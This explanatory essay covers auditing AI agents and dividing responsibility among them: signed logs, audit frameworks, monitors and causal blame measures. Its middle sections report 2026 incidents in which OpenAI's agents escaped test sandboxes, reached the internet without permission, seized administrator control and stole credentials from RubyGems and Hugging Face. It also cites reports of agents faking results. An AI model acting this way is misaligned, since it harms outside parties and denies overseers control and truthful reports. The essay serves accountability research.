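*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for catching misbehaving computers on a network whose members don't trust one another. Each computer, or node, logs the messages it sends and receives. It signs statements with a private key, and others can check its signature with its public key. If the buyer's agent and the shop's server both used PeerReview, it would work as follows.

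1. The agent gives each log entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which changes if anyone alters the data. The hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. In symbols, *h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)), where *s*, *t* and *c* are the entry's number, type and content, H is the function that computes hashes, and ‖ joins the pieces together. Anyone who alters entry 15 therefore also changes the hashes of entries 16, 17 and so on.
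2. When the agent requests a file, it logs the request, signs the new hash and sends the signature with the request. The server logs the receipt and sends back a signed hash of its own. Each side now holds the other's signed commitment to everything in its log up to that point. The agent can't later deny the request, and the shop can't invent one, because it would need the agent's signature.
3. A dishonest agent could still keep two logs and show a different one to each party. To prevent this, everyone who receives its signatures passes them to the agent's witnesses, a small set of other nodes that check on it. The witnesses demand all the entries between the earliest and the latest signature. If the agent kept two logs, it can't produce one chain that matches every signature.
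4. The witnesses replay the log. They start a copy of the reference program, the software that the node is supposed to run, and give it the inputs from the log. If its outputs differ from those in the log, the node is faulty, and the witnesses can prove this to anyone with the signed log.
5. If the agent doesn't answer a witness, the other nodes suspect it and can refuse to deal with it until it does. They don't count silence as proof, because the network may just be slow.

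This partly solves the problem of partial views. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with nodes that each have ten units of storage to lend. If a node grants five units to one neighbour and eight to another at the same time, each neighbour sees only its own grant, which looks valid. The witnesses see both grants because they have the whole log.

PeerReview guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty node on the path between the two, possibly an accomplice that passed the effect along. A node that never acknowledges a message will also end up under permanent suspicion. Accuracy means that correct nodes never expose or permanently suspect one another.

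The completeness guarantee depends on every faulty node having at least one honest witness. If PeerReview has to catch every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to networks of a few hundred nodes. If its users accept a small chance of missing a fault, the number of messages grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so much larger networks become practical.

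Some of this is harder on an open network. Each node needs one lasting identity, or an exposed node could return under another name. (Whether agents can have such identities while their owners stay anonymous is discussed later.) Somebody also has to act as witness. The shop's witnesses could read its messages, including customers' orders, which the shop may not want a competitor to see.

PeerReview is also not meant to detect some faults. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The log accurately records what the station reported, and nobody can correct the report without another source. They also imagine a storage network whose members may declare how much space they will contribute. A member who declares zero is freeloading but breaks no rule. A thousand crawlers that each stay within a site's limits would escape detection for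 the same reason.

### Why replay suits language models badly

In step 4, a difference between the replay and the log proves a fault only because the reference program is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so two honest runs of the same agent may visit different shops. A witness who treated every difference as a fault would keep accusing honest agents. If the witness allowed some differences, a dishonest agent could pass off a violation as random variation.

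A provider could reduce this randomness or record the random numbers. The witness would still need to run the same version of the model on software and hardware that give exactly the same results, and many providers don't let anyone copy their models. The provider could act as the witness itself, but it has an interest in the result.

Even a perfect replay would not tell the shop whether the buyer's agent infringed anyone's claims. PeerReview defines correct behaviour as whatever the reference program does, but here the dispute is about the language model's own behaviour. Suppose a witness runs the buyer's model again on the same inputs and it copies the customer list again. The witness has good evidence that nobody tampered with the agent, but the agent has still infringed the customers' claims.

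The signed log remains useful without replay. A witness could accept the model's choices as given and check the agent's actions against rules. Haeberlen and colleagues mention an earlier storage system, CATS, that checked its logs this way. For agents, one rule might be that they never open a file marked private without its owner's approval. But someone has to write the rules, and the log has to contain the facts needed to apply them.

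### What a useful record contains

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to specify those facts in *Auditable Agents*. They argue that nobody can be held to account for what an agent system does unless the system is auditable, meaning it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for somebody to reconstruct and judge what it did. In their view, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts, and the record must meet a separate requirement for each part.

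| The auditor asks | How Nian and colleagues measure the record | How the record could fail in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant acts it covers, and share of the necessary details it keeps | It shows a request but not which file the agent asked for |
| In what context? | Share of phases it covers, such as retries and approvals, and how much is missing | It leaves out that the server refused an earlier attempt |
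| Did the act comply with the rules? | Share of rules that it can decide, and the delay before it can | It has no field for who gave permission |
| Who was responsible? | Share of acts with a complete chain back to whoever started the job, and average length recovered | It stops at the agent that made the request |
| Can anyone trust the evidence? | A scale from no protection to digital signatures, and the time a check takes | The agent could have edited it |

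The row about rules corresponds to recognising an infringement. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that the third result always follows if the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains. For example, if a rule requires approval and a shop's log does not show who approved each request, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether any request was permitted, however detailed the log is otherwise.

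The scheme currently covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool needs the user's prior approval". It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. It also audits only the rules that a deployment has chosen to enforce, and these may not protect third parties. If the buyer's rules for her agent don't mention the shop's customers, an audit could correctly find that the agent complied with every rule even though it infringed the claims of everyone on the list.

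A signature can show that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but not that nobody changed it before then or that its entries are true. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found, for example, could have been signed and still been false. A separate program that the agent can't alter should therefore write the record.

A fuller record holds more personal data, so it also makes conflicts like the one over the buyer's log more likely. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it.

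### A broken chain of delegation

In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B. B uses a skill (an add-on written by somebody else) that calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records that B called the service, but not that A started the task or that B picked the skill while the task was running.

Suppose A is the buyer's agent, B belongs to a price-comparison company, and the outside service is the shop's server. The shop finds B in its log and complains to the comparison company. The company's log also starts with B, so it can't show that the request began with the buyer. Nobody can tell whether A asked for the customer list, B decided to fetch it, or the add-on fetched it without either agent asking.

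Nian and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the true chain with the part that an auditor can recover, starting from whoever carried out the act. If we leave the add-on aside, the true chain is B, A and the buyer. The auditor can recover only one of these three links from the log, so the act doesn't count as fully attributed. Suppose the same job included nine other acts, and the auditor can recover all three links for each. The share of fully attributed acts is then 9 out of 10, or 90%, and the average length recovered is (9 × 3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 2.8 links out of 3. Both figures are high even though nobody can trace the one act that anybody will complain about.

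Signed commitments like those in PeerReview would help trace part of the chain. If A signs its instruction and B keeps the signature with a record of the call it made, the company can show that A started the job. But if the instruction was only to compare prices, the signature doesn't show that A was trying to get the customer list. The buyer and the company would also each hold only half of the evidence. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict.

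With many agents, the chain becomes a network. In the Hugging Face attack, according to Wijk and colleagues, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of assignments while it was active, and its recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinating agent. The investigators could establish this because one company owned all the agents and held most of their messages. If the 30 agents had belonged to 30 owners, the investigators would have needed most of those owners to cooperate.

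### How much of this works today

Nian and colleagues support their proposals with measurements from three tools, all of which their own group developed.

One tool scans agents' code before anyone deploys them. In six well-known open-source projects, it reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. The researchers who ran it treat these problems as indirect evidence, reasoning that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The total may be too high, because when they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms. A safer figure for the six projects is probably 134, the number of findings the scanner rated with the highest confidence.

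Another tool, Aegis, sits between the model and the tools it uses, checks each action before it happens, and writes a signed record. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so signed records seem fast enough for ordinary use. But Aegis records only the acting agent and its session, not the full chain behind them, so it would not have solved the problem in the example with A and B.

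The last tool is for cases where the log is missing. It puts a faint statistical pattern into the text each agent writes, so an auditor with the right keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the experimenters removed every agent's identifiers, it scored between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the methods they compared it with scored at most 4.2%. Random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result may be less impressive than the comparison suggests, unless the scoring requires more than picking the right agent. The owner also has to add the pattern beforehand, which an owner with something to hide won't do.

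Nobody in the group has yet fully audited a deployed system. Nian and colleagues also studied only open-source projects, so companies may have better records than these measurements suggest.

### Two attacks by OpenAI's agents

Two attacks in 2026 show how long detection can take. In both cases, OpenAI was training or testing its own agents, so it was both their owner and their provider and was in the best position to have the records. The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates for the attack on RubyGems, the main public store of software packages for the programming language Ruby, come from TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* and Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026).

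| | RubyGems | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages and ran code on a documentation service's servers | Broke into production systems and took credentials, internal data and private code |
| When | From 5 May, mostly on 11 and 12 May | 11 to 13 July |
| Who noticed | RubyGems' security team, by 12 May | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| When OpenAI knew | By 12 September, when it had confirmed its agents' involvement | 20 July |
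| When the victim learned whose agents they were | Around 11 September, from outside researchers | 20 July, from OpenAI |
| Time from the main attack to that point | About four months | About nine days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and recognised it as one. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort warnings, connected several signals. The company then had AI agents reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because the log was full of attack commands and their safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a model that it could run on its own machines. By 16 July it could tell the public that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it could not say which model the system used, and it did not name an owner.

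OpenAI had evidence that Hugging Face needed to explain the attack, but did not at first know it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate a cybersecurity test. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Once the two companies compared their evidence, they realised in less than a day that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

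OpenAI staff had also noticed earlier signs of trouble but did not recognise the danger to anyone outside. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the board, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity put the package store out of service, and the next day staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning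 signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by monitoring the tests with the automatic review system it already used in its commercial products. When it later ran that system on some of the agents' transcripts, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The best source of proof that doesn't depend on either company's word is the investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Because the transcripts were so long, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the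 report, but the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. Readers can't rerun the analysis because most of the transcripts are private, whereas a PeerReview log would at least let any witness check the evidence.

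### Whose agents flooded RubyGems?

RubyGems noticed the attack quickly and stopped new registrations for four days. Its team knew that the packages were malicious, but not who had sent them. The purpose was also puzzling, because many of the packages fetched publicly available documents from British local councils. The agents infringed the documentation service's claim to keep strangers from running code on its servers and RubyGems' claim to keep its store free of malicious packages, but they infringed no claim to secrecy, since the documents were public.

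TechRadar credits RubyGems with the report that identified the agents. Other coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, credits the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit organisation, and this appears to be correct. The Collective's researchers argued that a language model had written the packages and that hundreds of them had "oai" in their name or author field. The "oai" label is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can add it to a package.

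The comparison with an earlier case is better evidence. A week earlier, the same organisation had reported that agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI confirmed that those agents were its own. The agents on RubyGems looked for similar documents by similar methods, and 1,397 of their packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Infosecurity Magazine says that the two groups had also accessed 49 of the same files. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing point. But another company's agents could have used the same service, so the evidence was still circumstantial.

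OpenAI then stated that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". According to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026), it confirmed that this happened during a training run. That admission is the best evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but it is weaker evidence of what they did. The tasks may well have been benign, though La Opinión reports packages with names such as "hack" and "evil", and the agents plainly used RubyGems in ways it does not allow.

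The statement also doesn't mention the most serious allegation, that the agents tried to steal users' keys for publishing packages. The researchers say RubyGems confirmed the method could have worked in certain circumstances. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, but the researchers can't rule it out. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's agents used the platform and makes an attempted theft likely, but it doesn't show that they stole anything.

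The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the later incidents, or found it and chose not to tell the victim. The Hugging Face case suggests another possibility, that one team at OpenAI may have seen what the agents were doing without knowing that it mattered to anyone outside.

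### Why disclosed cases cannot give a rate

Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth incident in September. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (The Decoder) says that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

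Such numbers can't be turned into a reliable estimate of how often agents infringe people's rights, because nobody knows what to divide them by. For the Hugging Face tests alone, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The attack counts as one incident in a list like METR's, but 700 agents took part, so counting each of them would give a rate hundreds of times higher than counting the attack once. Some of the 44 incidents also involved agents faking results for their own users, which may not have infringed any third party's rights.

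The number of actual cases is just as uncertain. If people noticed half of all infringements by agents, recognised half of those as the work of an agent, and disclosed half of those, the public would hear about one in eight. The true fractions are unknown and surely vary with the harm. People are more likely to notice two thousand malicious packages than a quietly copied address list, which might never be discovered.

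The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. The Nightingale Collective reported the RubyGems case a week after the wiki case, partly because its researchers had learned from the wiki what traces to search for. If that number doubles next year, agents may be misbehaving more often, or investigators may have become better at finding cases.

The known cases are also unrepresentative because many come from laboratories' own tests. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In a later evaluation, it found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The buyer's agent may therefore be much safer than the agents in these reports. But nobody is likely to spend six days reading its transcripts, so if it did copy the customer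 list, the case would probably never be counted.

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, which would help explain those cases. To estimate how often agents infringe claims, someone would also have to inspect a random sample of agent runs, including those nobody has complained about, and would need enough information about permissions to tell which runs infringed a claim.

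## How can responsibility be divided among many agents and owners?

Suppose the washing-machine shop's server goes down one Saturday morning, and this time the shop has a complete log. It shows eleven agents requesting prices at the same moment, and the shop knows who owns each of them. The shop still has to decide who should be held responsible for the morning's lost sales. No agent overloaded the server by itself, and every owner can truthfully say that the server would have failed without her agent.

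### Causing harm, being at fault and having to answer for it

The shop might be asking whether an owner's agent caused the failure, whether the owner was at fault, or whether she is accountable for it. People often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

A person can help to cause something and never have to account for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration. Two people meet on a bus because another passenger did not take the empty seat between them, and they later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody will ask him to justify it.

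Someone can also be at fault without causing harm. Suppose two owners each tell their own agent to delete the same rival shop's price list. The faster agent deletes it, and the slower one finds it already gone. The slower agent's owner behaved just as badly, but her agent caused no loss.

People sometimes have to answer for things that were not their fault. Ash emailed its owner's contacts an accusation against Haman Harasha because a researcher posing as the owner, Chris, had ordered it to. The recipients could still reasonably expect Chris to explain the email.

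### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to software in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Many people helped design, build and use the machine, and each could blame the others for the overdoses.

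Responsibility is hard to divide when many people contribute to a harm, no contribution is enough by itself to cause it, and nobody controls the whole. Open networks easily meet these conditions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that central oversight of a large system of agents may not be possible.

Thompson thought responsibility should depend on what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. In his view, other people's contributions don't excuse an official's own. He rejected always blaming whoever is at the top, and also blaming the whole group, because both approaches obscure what each person did. On this view, the problem of many hands is largely a lack of information about individuals. That is encouraging for the shop, which has a complete log, but most victims on an open network don't have one.

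### Machines that nobody could predict

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he named the responsibility gap. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias argued that this division fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because it may do something that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted or prevented. It then seems unfair to hold either of them responsible. The gap can arise even with one machine and one owner.

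One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. The buyer doesn't know which file her agent will open, but she can know that agents sometimes open files they shouldn't. She can answer for her decision to send it anyway, and for the precautions she took. This reply is weaker when the kind of harm is new. An owner may also create the gap himself. By his own account, MJ Rathbun's owner could not have predicted the agent's post about Shambaugh, but he had told the agent not to ask him.

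The gap is harder to close if there is no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and harms somebody years after its owner has died. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help, because this agent had one. They suggest making it possible to sanction the agent itself, for example by seizing its operating funds.

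Leibo and colleagues also consider spreading sanctions across several agents. The agent that did the harm would face the most severe sanctions, the agents supervising it might lose some capacity or face extra monitoring, and its peers could be put on probation together if they had failed in a duty to watch one another. This divides responsibility by role and would give agents' operators a reason to choose their partners carefully. But Leibo and colleagues admit that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return with new credentials. Seizing an agent's funds also compensates the victim only if the agent has any.

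### Outcomes for which no individual is responsible

*Responsibility Voids* (2011), by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, examines group decisions for which no member can individually be held responsible. Under their theory, which they set out more fully a year later, a person is responsible for an outcome when she acted as an autonomous agent, her act was causally relevant to the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. A void arises when the group produces an outcome but every member fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Learning more about the members would not remove the void, and a void can arise in a group made up only of people.

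The Saturday failure could be a responsibility void. Suppose the shop had published a limit of 20 requests a second for each visitor, and all eleven owners set their agents to exactly that limit. No owner could see the other agents or had reason to expect them. Each agent contributed to the failure, but if owners need some sign of a problem to have a reasonable opportunity to avoid it, none of them had that opportunity.

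The shop could look for someone responsible outside the group, which might be its own technician, who set a limit for each visitor but forgot to set one for the total. It could also hold the eleven owners responsible as a group. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that an organised group such as a company can be responsible in its own right, but eleven strangers who have no way to make decisions together are hardly such a group. Perhaps the most practical response is to tell the owners what happened, because they could then no longer say they had no warning if they sent their agents back at the same rate the following Saturday.

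### When an act counts as a cause

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the act. By this test, none of the eleven agents caused the server to fail, because it would have failed even if any one of them had not acted. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same puzzle in *Responsibility and Blame*, using an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. The votes obviously caused the victory, even though no single vote changed the result.

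Their solution uses a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An act is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. We can imagine changing some of the other circumstances so that the outcome depends on the act. In the imagined situation, the outcome happens with the act and doesn't happen without it. It must also still happen with the act if we put any of the steps linking the two back to the way they really went.
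3. The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous. If someone sneezes while throwing a rock at a bottle, only the throw is a cause of the bottle breaking.

If five people in the election had voted for the other candidate, the result would have been 6 to 5, and switching any of the six remaining votes would have changed the winner. Each vote is therefore a cause of the outcome.

The part about putting steps back deals with cases like the deleted price list. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw is not a cause, even though his rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. This is because when we remove Suzy's throw but put back the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives. For the same reason, the slower agent did not cause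 the loss of the price list.

The result depends on how much detail the model includes. If it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it can't distinguish the two children and counts both as causes. An investigator whose log omits the order of events would likewise be unable to distinguish the two agents.

### Six agents or eleven

Chockler and Halpern extend this definition to a degree of responsibility. If an act is a cause, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change to make the act decisive. If the act isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

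Suppose the shop's server fails above 100 requests a second, and six agents each send 20, for a total of 120. If any one of them had sent no requests, the server would have received 100 and kept running. Each agent is therefore decisive without any other changes, so k is 0 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1.

Eleven agents together send 220. If one stays away, the server still receives 200 and fails. An agent becomes decisive only if we imagine five of the others away, leaving six. So k is 5, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6. With n agents (n ≥ 6), the degree is 1/(n − 5).

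| Agents | Requests a second | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each agent | Sum of all degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | No failure | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 140 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 220 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 105 | 2,100 | 99 | 1/100 | 1.05 |

The last column shows that these degrees are not shares of a total. If the failure cost the shop €600 and every owner paid that loss multiplied by her agent's degree, six owners would pay €3,600 in total. The name is also slightly misleading, because the number only measures how close an act came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, and say that answering moral questions requires considering both.

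*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also criticizes the degree of responsibility for depending only on the size of the smallest group, including the agent, that could have changed the outcome together, and not on how many such groups the agent belongs to. Suppose human customers are sending the server 70 requests a second, agent A sends 60, and agents B and C send 20 each, for a total of 170. No agent could have saved the server by staying away alone. A and B could have saved it together, and so could A and C, but B and C could not. All three agents get a degree of 1/2, although A sent three times as many requests as either of the others and belongs to both pairs that could have saved the server.

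The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For the server, we can imagine the agents leaving one at a time in a random order. An agent's share is the probability that its departure is the one that lets the server recover. A's share is 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each. The shares always add up to 1, so the shop could use them to divide a bill. Identical agents get equal shares, with 1/6 each for six agents and 1/11 each for eleven.

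### Should responsibility shrink as offenders multiply?

On both measures, an owner's responsibility falls as more agents join in, even though her own agent does the same thing. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. People seem to think that a vote in a landslide matters less than a vote in a close election.

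It is less clear that they are right to think this about wrongdoing. Suppose six owners have ignored the shop's request to slow down, and then five more do the same. The original six have not behaved any better, and the shop is still offline. If fines followed the degree of responsibility, each of the six would pay a sixth of what she would have paid if the five had not joined in. With 105 agents, each owner would pay a hundredth of that amount. An owner who expected a large crowd would then have little reason to hold back, even though large crowds are what bring servers down.

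One owner might run all eleven agents. Each agent would then have a degree of responsibility of 1/6, but the owner could have prevented the failure with a single decision. In a model that represents that decision as one act, her degree is 1. An investigator therefore has to count owners, which is difficult when one person may control thousands of accounts.

Counting owners also gives odd results. Suppose one owner runs six of the eleven agents and five other owners run one each. If the model lets the first owner run either all six or none, the other five get a degree of responsibility of 0, because her six agents overload the server whatever the others do, and without them it survives. If the model also lets her run just one agent, the other five each get a degree of 1/2, because changing that one decision would make each of them decisive. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice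 of variables in a model may not be obvious, and here that choice determines whether the five owners caused the failure.

Compensation is a separate question from fault. The shop lost a fixed amount and shouldn't collect more than that, so each owner's share of the compensation may reasonably shrink as the number of owners grows. An owner's fault depends on what she did and what she knew. Having many fellow offenders is at most weak mitigation, and it doesn't reduce her duty to stop.

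### What an owner could have known

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It averages her degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible before she acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. If they all think that each of them is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

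Suppose an owner thinks it equally likely that her agent will be one of three, six or eleven agents, all starting together. Her degree of responsibility would be 0 with three agents, because they would do no harm, 1 with six, and 1/6 with eleven. Her degree of blame is the average, (0 + 1 + 1/6) ÷ 3, or about 0.39. If she was certain that only three agents would come, her degree of blame is 0.

That gives owners a reason to know as little as possible. Chockler and Halpern answer with the example of a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame for the patient's death if he is judged by what he believed, but a great deal if he is judged by what he should have known from the medical literature. A court can choose the second standard, and could apply it to an owner who never read the shop's published limits.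 But someone has to decide how much an owner should find out, because the formula doesn't specify it.

The formula also treats lawful and unlawful contributions alike. In the example with agents A, B and C, the human customers helped to overload the server too. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because people are known to do this when they identify causes. With a suitable standard of normality, an investigator could attribute the overload to the agents that broke the shop's limits and not to its ordinary customers.

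### Dividing responsibility for a simulated crash

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, calculated shares of responsibility for road accidents in a driving simulator. They also call their measure a degree of responsibility, but they base it on the Shapley value. Their method starts with a record of what every car did before a collision.

1. It takes one moment from the record and a group of cars, and supposes that those cars had acted as safely as possible at that moment while the others did what they really did.
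2. It supposes that every car drives as safely as possible from then on, which isolates the effect of that one moment.
3. It calculates how likely a collision would have been.
4. It repeats this for every group and every moment, and uses the Shapley value to divide the results among the cars.

Four cars can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, but thirty can form more than a billion. Niu and colleagues therefore developed shortcuts, such as first identifying which cars might be responsible. They tested the method on three accident scenarios from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and concluded that it helps explain accidents and rank the drivers by responsibility.

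The method tests whether a car could have prevented the collision, but a car that could have done so isn't necessarily at fault. A driver with a green light can often prevent a crash by braking for someone who has run a red one. The method also requires a model of how the world would have responded to different actions. Physics provides much of that model for cars, but nobody has a comparable one for a shop's server, a price-comparison service and a buyer's agent, all running different software.

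### Finding the agent that made a task fail

Language-model agents leave a text record, so another language model can read it and identify what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on Who&When, its collection of 184 failures from 127 systems. In each system, several agents cooperated to answer a question, usually by searching the web or reading files.

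Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several such errors, the experts chose the earliest. This took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first answers. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

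Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, as the investigator. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table gives averages over four settings, which differed in the type of system and in whether the investigator was given the correct answer to the original question.

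| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the agent was much better than guessing, but it still picked the wrong one almost half the time. The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing. Performance fell as the logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, did not do consistently better. These results can still help a developer who only wants to know which of her agents fails most often, because many of the errors cancel out over a large number of cases, but that doesn't help an owner facing a single accusation.

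These scores come from older models, and current models probably do better. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites newer methods that turn logs into causal graphs or use causal inference to find the error. The basic task has changed less. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, also scores an investigator on naming one agent and one step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), published in October, still looks for the earliest step that caused the failure and gives the investigator the transcript of the whole interaction.

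The crash simulations and Who&When both rely on complete logs, which owners on an open network rarely have. The agents in Who&When also took turns and worked together on one task. The experts looked for whatever made that task fail, which may have nothing to do with anyone's rights. If the buyer's agent copies the shop's customer list and then finds the lowest price, it has completed its task, so a benchmark of this kind would not count the copying as a failure.

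### Blame between parties to a contract

A contract between two parties can specify what each owes the other, so an investigator only needs to compare their conduct with its terms. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal language for such contracts, which can express obligations, prohibitions, permissions, and reparations for broken terms.

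In one example, two robots have to lift packages together. If a package stays on the floor, the outcome doesn't show which robot failed to help. The contract language therefore uses a record of what each robot attempted, as well as what succeeded. If robot 0 tried to lift and robot 1 didn't, robot 1 failed to help, but it breaks the contract only if it refuses a second time. A permission in this language requires the other party not to interfere, so it is closer to what Hohfeld called a claim than to a bare privilege.

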